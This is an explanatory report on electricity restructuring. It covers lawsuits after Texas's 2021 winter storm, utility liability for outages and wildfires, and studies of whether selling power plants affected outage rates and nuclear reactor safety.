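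On March 27, 2026, the Texas Supreme Court let stand the *Luminant* ruling, which ended the suits against generators. The court gave no explanation, so it did not decide whether generators owe customers a duty. Four of the nine justices did not take part. Sandie Haverlah, president of the Texas Consumer Association, told The Texas Tribune that the Legislature had acknowledged the generators' share of the blame through its winterization rules. Under the *Luminant* ruling, though, a generator that breaks those rules may owe customers nothing unless the Legislature changes the law.

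### ERCOT's immunity

ERCOT ordered the power cuts, but customers can't sue it either. In *CPS Energy v. Electric Reliability Council of Texas* (2023), the Texas Supreme Court decided two cases together. CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, alleged that ERCOT overcharged the market by $16 billion when it kept the price at $9,000 for 32 hours after calling off the power cuts. Panda Power, a group of investors, said it had spent billions on three plants because ERCOT forecast shortages, and that ERCOT then predicted a surplus after construction began.

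All nine justices agreed that complaints like these have to go to the Public Utility Commission first. Five also gave ERCOT sovereign immunity, which protects a state from being sued in its own courts without its consent. They reasoned that the Commission controls ERCOT's budget and operations, and that lawsuits could disrupt an essential service and drain public funds. According to JD Supra, the four dissenters noted that the court had never before given immunity to a "purely private entity", and the majority replied that ERCOT is accountable through the Legislature. According to the Texas Tribune's *ERCOT can’t be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (2023), the decision would probably also free ERCOT from thousands of storm victims' claims.

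Restructuring greatly expanded what this immunity covers. Utilities founded ERCOT in 1970 to coordinate their planning and operations, but each utility still ran its own part of the grid. Since 2001, ERCOT has run the wholesale market and been responsible for the whole grid's reliability. Separation therefore moved important decisions from utilities to a body that customers can't sue.

However, suing ERCOT might not have made it more careful. It is a nonprofit funded by a fee on the market, so customers would probably have paid the damages.

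Panda's case shows a different drawback of separation. An integrated utility that built too many plants would have relied on its own forecast, and it could have asked regulators to let it charge customers for the surplus. A merchant owner has to rely on someone else's forecast and bear the loss if it is wrong.

### The wires companies

The wires companies chose which customers to cut off. The plaintiffs say these companies promised rotating outages but left some homes without heat for days, cut power to gas facilities despite a warning a decade earlier, and had no proper plan for such a storm. In 2024 another Houston appeals court dismissed the ordinary negligence claims but let claims of gross negligence and intentional nuisance continue. According to The Texas Lawbook, the court ruled that wires companies have no common-law duty of care in emergency power cuts.

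The Texas Supreme Court's *In re Oncor Electric Delivery Co. LLC* narrowed the case again in June 2025. The court dismissed the nuisance claims because the companies had not caused the cold. It also found the gross negligence claims inadequate but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. Gross negligence requires that the defendant knowingly ignored an extreme risk. The court did not consider the companies' decisions in the first moments of the emergency grossly negligent, because they had to cut power immediately. It left open claims about their planning and their conduct over the following hours and days.

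To succeed, the plaintiffs have to allege that the companies could have reduced the injuries while still obeying ERCOT's guidelines, which have the force of law. A company that follows the guidelines therefore has a strong defense even if they are poor, and ERCOT is immune from damages claims for writing them badly.

| Defendant | What it controlled | Result for storm victims |
|---|---|---|
| Gas producers | Fuel supply | The trial court dismissed the claims |
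| Generators | Winterization and fuel contracts | The courts dismissed all claims, finding no duty to retail customers |
| ERCOT | The size and timing of the power cuts | The trial court dismissed the claims, and ERCOT has immunity |
| Wires companies | Which customers lost power | Plaintiffs may rewrite their gross negligence claims |
| Retail companies | Customers' contracts | The trial court dismissed the claims |

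In March 2026 only the suits against the wires companies were still active, and Curriden reported that the companies planned to use the arguments that had worked for the generators. The Texas Supreme Court has yet to decide whether the wires companies owed customers a duty, or whether a clause on events beyond their control protects them. TCJL's *SCOTX Orders Nuisance Claims Against Transmission and Distribution Utilities Dismissed* objects that earlier rulings left these companies to face a $10 billion lawsuit alone. TCJL filed a brief supporting the wires companies, but it has a point about incentives. The wires companies, which had to share out the shortage, may still have to pay even though the generators that failed to produce enough power have escaped liability.

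### Would an integrated utility have been liable?

Integrated utilities were also protected from lawsuits, because their tariffs, the regulator-approved documents that set prices and terms, often limited what customers could recover after an outage. In *Houston Lighting & Power Co. v. Auchan USA, Inc.* (1999), a transformer failure left a grocery store without power for about fifteen hours and cost it $258,755 in spoiled food and lost profits. The tariff of the utility, which was still integrated, limited its liability to repairing certain electrical equipment belonging to the customer. The Texas Supreme Court held that this limit applied even if the utility had been negligent.

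Such limits were common. Pierce (2002), in *Regional Transmission Organizations*, explains that the typical tariff barred claims for economic losses caused by negligence, but not claims for physical injury or gross negligence. When Texas regulators restructured the market, they reconsidered their limit and kept it for the wires companies. Pierce had testified in favor of keeping it.

Most Texans who lost money in 2021 would therefore probably have recovered little from an integrated utility. Claims for deaths and injuries would have had a better chance, though that depends on the tariff's wording. In *CenterPoint Energy Resources Corp. v. Fernando Ramirez and Minerva Ramirez*, the Texas Supreme Court held that a gas utility's tariff blocked a personal injury claim even by a customer's houseguests.

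Integration would have made the most difference to gross negligence claims. Customers could have argued that an integrated utility ignored ten years of warnings about freezing plants, which is easier to call conscious indifference than a rushed decision in a control room is. The utility could not have blamed a separate wires company or denied a relationship with its customers. It could still have pointed out that winterization was voluntary, so the claim might have failed. Under the *Luminant* ruling, customers can't bring this claim against a generator.

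### Should utilities pay for outages?

Liability has an advantage over detailed rules because the owner usually knows a plant's weak points better than a regulator. An owner who has to pay for customers' losses will look for the cheapest way to prevent them. Payne, in *Reliance and Reliability* (2025), argues that customers should have ways to recover damages from investor-owned utilities. Payne notes that utilities judged on average outage times have a reason to restore crowded areas first, even if some customers wait days or weeks. Compensation that grows with the length of an outage would give utilities a reason to restore those customers' power sooner.

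In *Holding Distribution Utilities Liable for Outage Costs* (2013), the economist Tim Brennan compares two forms of liability. Under strict liability, the utility pays for every outage, however careful it was. Courts don't have to judge its conduct, but Brennan warns that prices rise because customers who are sure of compensation take fewer precautions. In effect, everyone has to buy outage insurance from the utility. Under a negligence rule, the utility pays only if it was careless. Customers still have a reason to protect themselves, but a court or regulator has to decide how much tree trimming or winterization was enough.

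The insurance would also be a bad deal for households. Businesses bear about 97 percent of the cost of interruptions, according to *Electric Power Resilience*. If utilities paid those losses and spread the cost across all customers, households would subsidize factories and offices. Pierce adds that a large company knows what an outage would cost it and can buy insurance or a backup generator, while a utility has to serve every customer at a set price. In the Houston case, insurance covered most of the grocery store's loss.

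This is a good argument against paying for spoiled stock and lost production, but a poor one for denying compensation to families whose relatives froze to death at home. Few households can afford a backup generator, and insurance can't undo a death. A utility could avoid much of the subsidy by paying only for deaths and injuries, or by letting each customer choose a level of compensation and pay a matching premium.

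Liability is also a weak incentive if the company can pass the cost on. Pierce expects a regulated transmission operator to recover negligence damages through its rates, so customers would pay for its mistakes. Regulators would have to make shareholders bear the cost, but some have done nearly the opposite. Resources' *Everybody's talking about power outages* describes a Maryland rule that compensated utilities for the electricity they failed to sell during the first 24 hours of an outage.

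Merchant generators have no captive customers to charge, so liability would affect their profits more directly. But a court would struggle to divide the harm among them, because so many plants failed at once in 2021 that keeping any one of them running would almost never have prevented a blackout. A fixed penalty for each undelivered MWh, like the one Joskow and Tirole propose, would avoid that problem.

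### Pacific Gas and Electric's fires

California shows that even heavy liability may not be enough to prevent disasters. Its courts can make a utility pay for property that its equipment burns, even if the utility was not careless. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) kept its wires after restructuring, so it was responsible for any fires they started. Payne cites reporting that PG&E's equipment contributed to several deadly wildfires within a decade, including the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed at least 85 people.

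The Camp Fire began when a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission line that was nearly a century old. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of wildfire claims. Prosecutors blamed poor inspection and maintenance for the fire, and in 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

PG&E had the duty to maintain the line and the means to do it, so a gap between separate companies can't explain the neglect. Part of the explanation may be that such fires, like severe Texas freezes, are rare and can cost more than the shareholders can lose. A fire may also start decades after a skipped inspection, when different managers are in charge.

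Liability for fires also gives a utility a reason to cut power. If it has to pay for fires but not for outages, switching off lines in dry, windy weather is cheaper than leaving them on. PG&E did this in 2019, cutting power to hundreds of thousands of customers at a time.

The disasters led PG&E to propose burying 10,000 miles of power lines. But PG&E also earns a regulated return on burying lines, which it does not earn on the inspections that might have found the worn hook.

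## Do customers of restructured utilities have more outages?

Nobody has shown convincingly that customers of restructured utilities have more outages. A direct test would track outages at US utilities from before they sold their power plants until several years afterwards, and compare them with outages at similar utilities that kept theirs. No such study appears to exist. Researchers have instead measured costs, investment, faults on national grids, newspaper reports and the effects of penalties, with mixed results.

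Most outages begin on local wires, which remain a regulated monopoly in every state. Selling power plants could still affect outages by changing the company that runs those wires.

### Costs and investment after a sale

Kwoka, Ozturk and Pollitt (2008), in *Divestiture Policy and Operating Efficiency in U.S. Electric Power Distribution*, studied the local wires businesses of 73 investor-owned utilities from 1994 to 2003. Of these utilities, 28 gave up at least half of their generating plant. The average share of their power that these 28 produced themselves fell from 69 to 19 percent. Kwoka, Pollitt and Sergici published a later version of the study in 2010.

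Kwoka and his coauthors scored each business's efficiency every year against that year's best performers. They measured what a business delivered by its electricity sales, number of customers and length of lines. The average score was 0.69, which means that a combination of the best performers could have delivered the same as a business with that score for 69 percent of its operating cost.

For the 28 utilities as a group, scores hardly changed after divestiture, but the eight that divested under state orders did worse. Compared with utilities that kept their plants, the eight saw their scores fall by 0.029, or about 4 percent of the average, which could be chance. When Kwoka and colleagues analyzed the eight separately, scores fell by 0.148, or about 20 percent, from the second year onward, and the fall was highly significant. This larger estimate is less reliable because it comes from only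 eight utilities and doesn't compare them directly with those that did not divest. A broader measure that included new capital spending fell significantly, by 0.055, in the full comparison.

This study, like the cost study by Pollitt and colleagues, did not measure outages. A wires company that hired more repair crews would score lower even if it cut its outages by a third, so the lower scores could reflect either waste or better service.

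Cicala (2022), in *Restructuring the Rate Base*, criticizes this research for leaving out existing lines and equipment, which account for most of the cost of a distribution system. Cicala used records from 1993 to 2009 to compare 41 utilities that divested with nearby utilities of similar size that didn't. Nine years after divestiture, the average divested utility had about $450 million (9.5 percent) more invested in its wires than the comparison predicted. Most of the extra money went into local distribution.

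According to Cicala, a utility without plants could earn a regulated return only on its wires, and cheaper generation let it invest more in them without raising customers' bills. The finding is evidence against the idea that separated wires companies underinvested in equipment. But Cicala could not tell whether the money paid for improvements that customers value or for equipment sitting in warehouses. And because tree trimming is an operating expense, a utility could buy more equipment while neglecting tree trimming.

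Larsen, LaCommare and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Changes in the Reliability of the U.S. Electric Power System*, found no significant link between a utility's spending on its wires in one year and better reliability in the next. They suspect this is because the spending totals combine preventive work, which reduces outages, with repairs, which rise after a bad year.

### Studies that measured reliability

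Economists who compared US states found less reliable supply where independent companies produced more of the power. Independent producers don't choose states at random, so the economists used only the differences in the producers' market share that ISO membership could predict. This method, called instrumental variables, is valid only if ISO membership affects outages solely through that share. That is doubtful, because many states that joined ISOs also introduced retail choice and froze prices.

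Another problem is that the reliability data begin only after 2000, when the independent producers' share in restructured states was about to decline. In those years ISO membership predicted a smaller share of independent producers, the opposite of what the economists found over the longer period. They acknowledge the reversal but argue that the link is still strong enough to use. Their result justifies further study but is weak evidence that selling plants caused outages.

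An econometric study of 15 OECD countries from 1987 to 2013 examined three reforms separately: opening the market to new companies, privatization, and splitting up integrated companies. The researchers scored each reform from 0 to 6 and related the scores to several measures of reliability. None of the reforms had a significant effect on the reliability of the wires, measured as minutes of disturbance relative to the length of the grid. But the researchers had these data for only eight European countries from 2002 and three more from 2009, so they could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier study of 14 continental European countries from 2001 to 2010 found that splitting up companies made networks less reliable.

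The OECD researchers did find that reform went with less spare generating capacity. Available capacity averaged 1.19 times peak demand. Fully opening the market lowered that ratio by about 0.17, and the greatest degree of separation in the data lowered it by about 0.22, while privatization raised it by up to 0.15. A smaller margin increases the risk of a shortage, but it could also mean that countries stopped paying for plants they didn't need. It affects customers only when demand exceeds the available capacity, and most of their outages have other causes.

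In *Does Liberalisation cause more electricity blackouts?*, Yu and Pollitt (2009) counted newspaper reports of small blackouts in 69 countries and other locations in Europe, Latin America and Asia between 1998 and 2007. They found no significant link between the number of small blackouts and liberalization, a broad term for market reforms. They conclude that heavy coverage of a few large blackouts gave people the impression that outages had increased.

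Newspaper reports are a poor substitute for utility records. Newspapers may report a small blackout in Denmark but ignore one in a country where the power fails every week. That would make less reformed, poorer countries look more reliable than they are, so the counts are probably biased against liberalization. The counts are also rough enough to hide a real effect. Yu and Pollitt report that service improved after the reforms in Argentina and Brazil, but both countries also privatized utilities, which could have improved service without any separation.

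These studies give some reason to worry about spare generating capacity. Their results on national grids conflict, and they provide almost no evidence about local wires in the United States.

### How regulators pay the wires company

The wires company's incentives depend heavily on how its regulator sets prices. Under incentive regulation, the regulator fixes prices or revenue for several years and lets the company keep some or all of what it saves. The company can save by working more efficiently or by letting service get worse. *Incentive Regulation and Its Application to Electricity Networks* (Joskow, 2008) reviews the theory of such plans and the limited research on how they have worked.

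Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) studied incentive regulation using data on 78 large US utilities from 1993 to 1999. They found that it was associated with longer outages, though not clearly with more frequent ones, and that quality standards offset the effect. This pattern makes sense if companies cut spending on repair crews, because smaller crews take longer to restore power but don't cause more faults at first.

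In *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, Malla studied 62 US investor-owned utilities in 19 states between 1998 and 2011. Utilities under standards that penalized or rewarded them for their reliability averaged 108 minutes of interruption a year, 25 percent less than the 144 minutes for other utilities. After Malla adjusted for utility size, customer density, the share of lines underground and sales per customer, the standards were associated with outages just under 4 percent shorter and had no significant effect on how often customers lost power. Comparing simple averages would have greatly overstated the standards' effect, and could also overstate the effect of restructuring in a comparison of restructured and traditional states.

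Utilities with standards also spent more per customer on operations and maintenance, and Malla suggests that this spending is how they shortened outages. The method assumes that a utility's unmeasured characteristics are unrelated to whether it has a standard. If regulators tend to impose standards after a few unusually bad years, a return to normal will look like a benefit of the standards.

The largest reported improvement comes from Latin America and the Caribbean. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) examined 143 distribution companies there from 2003 to 2019. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, SAIDI fell by an average of 40 percent and SAIFI by 45 percent. These companies may have had much more room to improve than American ones, and other changes in the same years could explain part of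 the decline.

Research on power plants also suggests that incentives can matter more than ownership. Kwoka and colleagues cite a study by Bushnell and Wolfram, who found that plants became about 2 percent more fuel-efficient after utilities sold them. Plants that utilities kept but ran under incentive regulation improved by about the same amount.

### The national trend

Two studies from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, show that outages became longer in the years after restructuring. *An Examination of Temporal Trends in Electricity Reliability* (Eto, LaCommare and colleagues, 2012) covers up to ten years of reports from 155 utilities, which together made about half of US electricity sales. The frequency and duration of outages both rose by about 2 percent a year between 2000 and 2009. But a simpler analysis of the last four of those years showed an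 improvement, and normal year-to-year variation was much larger than the trend.

Larsen and colleagues extended this work to 195 utilities with about 70 percent of electricity sales and up to 13 years of data. After they adjusted for weather and differences between utilities, SAIDI still rose by almost 10 percent a year with major events included, a rate that would triple it in about 12 years. Without major events, it rose by slightly more than 1 percent a year. They conclude that most of the trend is due to major events becoming more severe.

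Neither study included restructuring among its explanations. Both grouped together utilities that had sold their power plants and utilities that hadn't, so the trend can't show which group did worse.

Federal data now cover the whole country. EIA's *Average frequency and duration of electric distribution outages vary by states* (2018) gives averages of 1.3 interruptions and four hours without power for 2016. The 2024 averages given earlier were 1.5 interruptions and 611 minutes, or about ten hours. Major events accounted for all but 126 of those minutes, and 2024 was an exceptional hurricane year. The difference between the two years is therefore weak evidence of how well utilities maintained their wires.

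Records of large blackouts cover a longer period. Hines, Apt and Talukdar analyzed NERC's reports from 1984 to 2006, which start long before the state reforms and end several years after them. They found that large blackouts did not become less frequent, even after adjusting for growth in demand. That is disappointing after two decades of better technology, but it does not show that reliability began to decline with restructuring.

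The record is also hard to interpret because a few very large blackouts can dominate a decade's total. Yu and Pollitt describe an analysis of NERC data from 1984 to 1998, in which very large blackouts were much more common than an exponential distribution would predict. Changes in the rules for reporting emergencies have caused sudden jumps in the number of recorded events, and officials don't know how many go unreported.

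### Other changes in the same years

Weather can easily hide the effect of a reform. Larsen and colleagues found that SAIDI including major events was 56 percent higher when a utility's average wind speed was 5 percent above its long-term level, and 75 percent higher when it was 10 percent above. A 10 percent increase in precipitation was associated with a 10 percent increase in SAIDI. If the Northeast, where many states restructured, had a few windy years after the reforms while the Southeast did not, a simple comparison of the two regions would make outages caused by wind look like an effect of restructuring.

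Maintenance cuts can take years to cause outages. A utility that skips one round of tree trimming may have few extra outages until the branches reach the wires several years later. Outages may then rise under new owners, even if they have restored the budget. Poles, cables and transformers also wear out whoever owns the company, and equipment installed during a building boom in the 1960s will all get old at the same time. A study that ends three years after a sale could miss the effect of a maintenance cut, but researchers who follow the utility for twenty years may confuse that effect with aging.

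Mergers often accompanied the sales. Kwoka and colleagues describe how state regulators persuaded utilities to sell power plants in return for permission to merge, payment for unprofitable past investments, or incentive regulation. For example, American Electric Power could take over another utility, Central and South West, only if the companies sold more than 1,000 megawatts of generating capacity in Texas. A merged company may close local depots, combine its repair crews or replace its computer systems. If its outages then get longer, the merger is as plausible a cause as the sale.

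Rate freezes are a particularly serious rival explanation because they put direct pressure on the maintenance budget. Suppose a utility spends $30 million a year on trimming and inspections and cuts this by a fifth. If regulators reset its prices every year, the $6 million annual saving soon goes to customers, but if prices stay frozen for four years, the utility keeps $24 million. Inflation adds to the pressure because, at 3 percent a year, costs would be almost 13 percent higher by the end of the freeze and the utility could not charge more to cover them.

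California shows how severe the pressure could become. A utility close to bankruptcy has good reason to postpone any work that can wait, including work on its wires.

Researchers could separate the two explanations because freezes and plant sales did not always coincide. If freezes caused the increase in outages, outages should also have increased at utilities that had a freeze but kept their plants, and should have declined some time after the freeze ended. Cicala found that annual investment in the wires kept growing after divestiture, so any shortage of money for equipment was probably temporary. No similar study covers maintenance, and the federal outage data begin too late to settle the question.

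### When better records look like worse service

Utilities also changed how they counted outages. Many once relied on customers' phone calls and handwritten logs, then installed outage management systems that automatically record who lost power and for how long. Eto and colleagues found that utilities reported longer outages after installing or upgrading such a system, which suggests that the older methods had missed some of the time customers spent without power. The upward trend remained after they adjusted for the new systems, so better recording explains only part of the increase.

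This could mislead a study of restructuring. In a hypothetical example, customers of all three utilities actually lose power for 120 minutes a year, both before and after 2001. Manual records capture 75 percent of that time, and the automated system captures 95 percent.

| Utility | Sold its plants in 2001 | Automated its records in 2001 | Recorded SAIDI before | Recorded SAIDI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
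| A | Yes | Yes | 90 minutes | 114 minutes |
| B | No | No | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| C | No | Yes | 90 minutes | 114 minutes |

Selling plants added no outages, but a difference-in-differences comparison of A with B shows an increase of 24 minutes, or 27 percent. The calculation is correct, but the estimate is wrong because A changed in two ways and B changed in neither. Comparing A with C gives the right answer of zero. The error can also hide an improvement. If A's true outages had fallen by 10 percent to 108 minutes, its recorded SAIDI would still have risen from 90 to about 103.

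Leaving out major events doesn't solve the problem. Under the IEEE standard, the threshold for a major event is based on the utility's outage data from the past five years. After a utility automates its records, ordinary bad days look worse, so more of them may pass the threshold and be left out. The figure without major events could then be too low for several years.

States also defined major events differently. Eto and LaCommare (2008), in *Tracking the Reliability of the U.S. Electric Power System*, gathered 2006 reports from 123 utilities in 37 jurisdictions. Only 21 state commissions formally defined a major event, and only four of those used the IEEE definition. For nine utilities that reported under both the IEEE definition and their own, the choice did not seem to bias the results. Eto and colleagues later found that utilities using the IEEE standard reported better reliability,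 but they could not rule out that other differences between utilities explained this. The nine-utility comparison is small but fairer because it applies both definitions to the same outages.

### Why restructured states were different

Cicala explains that a state was more likely to restructure if its retail prices were far above the wholesale price of power. Utilities that later divested were also larger and sold less of their power to industry. Cicala matched 41 of the 44 divested utilities with up to five utilities of similar size within 500 miles. Leaving out the other three also changed the divested group's averages.

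| Average in 1997 | Later divested | Did not divest | Later divested, matched | Did not divest, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital | $6.1 billion | $3.6 billion | $6.6 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Residential price per kilowatt-hour | 11 cents | 8 cents | 11 cents | 8 cents |
| Industrial share of sales | 32% | 37% | 31% | 39% |

Matching made the two groups of utilities closer in size, but the price gap remained and the difference in industrial sales grew. There is limited room to improve the matching, because only 79 of the 123 utilities in the data kept their plants.

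A difference-in-differences study compares changes in outages, so a permanent difference between utilities, such as 50 extra minutes of outages caused by hills and forests, cancels out. A difference that affects the trend can still bias the result. For example, regulators in a state with high prices may have refused rate increases for years before the reform, which left the utility with older equipment. Outages there might have grown faster in the following decade even without the reform.

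Missing data could also distort the comparison. Larsen and colleagues had good coverage of every region except the one made up of Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee. None of these states broke up its utilities, so a study using these data would lack part of the most natural comparison group.

### What a convincing study would need

The basic unit should be the utility and not the state, because utilities in the same state sold their plants at different times or kept them. For each one, a researcher would need:

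- SAIFI and SAIDI for at least five years before the sale and ten years after it, with local faults separate from failures of plants and transmission lines
- the dates of any freeze, merger, incentive plan or quality standard
- the date when the utility automated its records, and preferably a period in which it used both systems
- local measures of wind, ice, rainfall and tree growth

The comparison is reliable only if the utilities that sold their plants and those that didn't had similar outage trends before the reforms. The researcher should also treat the reform as starting on the date of the law, or leave out the years between the law and the sale. Kwoka and colleagues report that in states that restructured, plants' labor and other non-fuel costs fell by 3 to 5 percent before any sale, apparently because the owners were preparing for it. If utilities also cut spending on their wires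 during that time, the years just before the sale would already include part of the reform's effect.

Some of the necessary records probably exist. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka had outage data from as early as 1993, and the Lawrence Berkeley researchers collected reports from 2000 onward. But Eto and LaCommare found that only 35 commissions required regular reports in 2006, up from 25 in a 2004 survey. Many utilities may therefore have no usable figures from before the reforms.

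Even complete records might not reveal a small effect. The 41 divesting utilities in Cicala's comparison amount to fewer than 41 independent cases, because companies in the same state have the same law, regulator and storms. Suppose a researcher has 15 states that restructured and 25 that did not, and that for unrelated reasons the states' changes in SAIDI typically differ from the average by 30 percentage points. The researcher could not distinguish an effect of less than about 20 percent from chance. With a good study, the researcher could therefore rule out a large decline in local reliability due to restructuring, but would probably not detect an extra ten minutes of outages a year.

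## Did power plants become less safe after utilities sold them?

Power plants are easier to study than local wires because every US nuclear reactor must report its output and safety problems to federal agencies, whoever owns it. At the end of 1998, utilities still owned all the country's reactors. By 2007, 48 of the 103 had passed to merchant generators, though some only moved to an unregulated affiliate of the same parent company, as Commonwealth Edison's reactors in Illinois did. Utilities kept the other 55, which provide a comparison group.

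Reactors produced more power after utilities sold them, and no study has found that they became less safe by the usual measures. But those measures are a poor guide to the risk of a severe accident.

### Fears and hopes

Some policymakers worried that the new owners would ignore safety, while others expected them to manage the reactors better (Hausman, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, 2014). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, commissioned a study of the possible dangers. For that study, *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001), Bier and colleagues looked for lessons in US airlines, US railroads and British nuclear power, where governments had loosened economic controls but kept safety rules.

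The main fear was that merchant owners, who can't automatically charge customers for safety work, would cut staff or postpone repairs. The hope was that they would try harder to avoid expensive safety problems, and that a company running many reactors would have more expertise than a utility with one or two.

Bier and colleagues found mixed evidence on how deregulation affects safety. Airlines waited longer between engine overhauls, yet one study found no increase in engine failures. Railroads cut their workforce in half but spent five times as much on track, and accidents related to track condition declined. However, federal investigators named understaffing and fatigue as factors in several major rail accidents. In Britain, competition made nuclear managers pay more attention to equipment and safety rules, but plants lost so many experienced staff that regulators began requiring approval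 for major organizational changes.

Safety problems were also linked to financial trouble, especially at small, unprofitable companies. Bier and colleagues warned against expecting US reactors to match the better safety records that airlines and railroads had after deregulation, because other changes had helped those industries. Aviation technology was already improving, for example, and railroads became more profitable once they could abandon routes that lost money.

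### More power from the same reactors

*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in reactors' operating performance. Most of the increase came from shorter outages. At average wholesale prices, the extra power was worth $2.5 billion a year.

The study compared reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, using monthly data from 1970 to 2009. According to *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019), higher operating costs and new equipment offset about 14 percent of the extra revenue, so the new owners did not get more power simply by spending less.

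Owners had a large incentive to keep reactors running. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker 2011), a summary of the research, puts the profit from each extra hour of operation at about $120,000 for a typical plant. Two 1,000-megawatt reactors earn roughly that much in an hour at $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh), before fuel costs. After a sale, shareholders instead of customers bore the loss from an idle reactor.

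Part of the improvement could have been a recovery from an unusually bad period. Ten reactors had outages of a year or more between 1996 and 1998, when NRC inspections were stricter, and seven later passed to merchant owners. But Davis and Wolfram got similar results when they left out the reactors with long outages. They also found that consolidation, which left three companies in control of a third of US nuclear capacity, explained very little of the improvement.

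A sale may not have been necessary to create this incentive. In 1988 California began paying Pacific Gas and Electric, still an integrated utility, a fixed price for every kilowatt-hour from its Diablo Canyon reactors, and their output rose substantially. Other states tried weaker incentives, with mixed success.

### Did safety improve too?

A reactor that runs for more hours has more opportunities to malfunction, and an owner could shorten outages by skipping maintenance. Hausman therefore tested whether the extra output made reactors less safe.

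In this difference-in-differences study, Hausman aligned the sold reactors by sale date and compared them with reactors that utilities had kept, adjusting for differences in size and technology. The median reactor was sold in 2001.

| Measure | What it records | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction | They are rare, so chance has a large effect |
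| Fires | Fires at the plant | They are also rare |
| Escalated enforcement | The NRC's more serious actions against rule-breaking | It depends on what inspectors find |
| Radiation exposure | The doses that workers receive | Skipping maintenance can also reduce it |

All four measures improved at the merchant reactors relative to the others. Hausman describes the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare, but found similar results with several versions of the method. Even an unchanged number of events would have been a good result, because a reactor that produces 10 percent more power with the same number of malfunctions has about 9 percent fewer malfunctions per unit of power.

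Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered problems in the data and method. The effect became much smaller and less statistically significant. It was not significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009.

Two years can matter so much partly because there are few events. US reactors had 831 automatic emergency shutdowns from 1999 to 2009, or 0.73 per reactor each year. At that rate, 48 reactors would have about 35 a year, and chance would typically move the total up or down by about six, or 17 percent. If the merchant reactors happened to have few shutdowns for a few years, that could therefore look like an effect of the sales. But leaving out years makes any real effect harder to detect, and the new owners may have needed several years to improve their plants.

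Hausman's *Comment* (2019) responded to these criticisms in the same journal. The dispute is about how much safety improved, if at all. Lei and Tsai's result weakens the claim that the sales made reactors safer, but it doesn't show that the sales made reactors more dangerous. It also concerns only initiating events, so it doesn't affect Hausman's findings on fires, enforcement and radiation exposure.

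### When safety pays

Hausman's explanation is that merchant owners improved maintenance because an unsafe event costs them more than the repair. The plant may also have to shut down, and its owner then loses the profit from selling power. A simple formula shows when this is enough to make safety work worthwhile:

Owner's yearly gain = reduction in the chance of a breakdown × (repair cost + profit lost during the shutdown) – cost of the work – profit lost while doing the work

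Suppose a reactor earns a profit of $50,000 for every hour it runs. A yearly inspection costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a breakdown by 5 percentage points. Repairing a breakdown would cost $10 million.

| Shutdown after a breakdown | Gain if inspectors can work during refueling | Gain if the inspection needs an extra 48-hour shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $1.3 million | –$1.1 million |
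| One year, on the NRC's orders | $21.4 million | $19.0 million |

If skipping the inspection risked only a 30-day shutdown, the owner would pay for it during refueling but would not stop the reactor to do it. High profits encourage maintenance during refueling but discourage maintenance that requires stopping the reactor. If the risk were a year-long shutdown, the inspection would be worthwhile either way. A regulated utility has less reason to do the work, but also less reason to avoid stopping the reactor.

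Hausman's explanation therefore depends on a regulator that is able and willing to close unsafe plants. The NRC kept this power after the sales. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, also continued to inspect plants and compare their performance. Owners have a reason to support these inspections, because a serious accident at one reactor could lead the government to restrict all of them.

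Other research suggests that close oversight helps. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, by Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, found that US plants farther from the NRC's regional office had more safety incidents and staff less well trained for emergencies. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors reviewed for longer before receiving an operating license later had fewer reportable safety events. Both findings are correlations, but they fit the view that the sales went well partly because strong safety regulation remained in place.

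### Reactors in other countries

Benson extended Davis and Wolfram's work to nearly all the world's commercial reactors, using data from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The main measure was availability, the share of a reactor's maximum output that it could supply. Unlike actual output, availability doesn't fall when a grid operator asks a working reactor to produce less.

In the United States and Canada, separating privately owned reactors from the regulated wires business was associated with an increase in availability of about 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Elsewhere the gains were modest or absent. In the four European countries that restructured early (Britain, Spain, Sweden and Finland), private reactors in competitive markets were no more reliable when separated from the wires business. Worldwide, government-owned reactors that were separated but had no competitive wholesale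 market were about 6 percentage points less reliable than integrated ones.

| Average, 2009–2018 | Availability | Output lost to unplanned problems |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 92.1% | 1.7% |
| United States | 90.8% | 1.9% |
| World, excluding Japan | 82.9% | 4.6% |
| Canada | 80.4% | 5.3% |
| France | 75.4% | 8.9% |
| Britain | 74.6% | 13.3% |

Britain separated the ownership of its reactors and power lines early and thoroughly, but its reactors did worst of the six. Most have a gas-cooled design that is rare elsewhere, so their poor record may have little to do with ownership.

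Benson's findings are preliminary. Early results from another method suggested smaller effects or none. That method was meant to account for countries not restructuring at random, but Benson suspected errors in the analysis. The study also counts a reactor as separated if it moved to a sister company under the same parent, so it can't show whether a full sale works better than a legal separation.

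One Canadian case suggests that the right to profit from better operation may matter more than ownership of the plant. In 2001, Ontario's government-owned generating company leased eight reactors to Bruce Power, a private partnership that paid for expensive repairs to bring idle reactors back into service. The province still owns the plant, but Bruce Power receives a long-term contract price for each MWh, so it loses money when a reactor stops.

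### Less investment in fossil plants

Nuclear reactors are a favorable case for merchant ownership. They are cheap to run once built, so an owner wants them operating almost all the time. Many plants that burn coal, oil or gas run only when demand is high, and their owners have less to gain from new investment.

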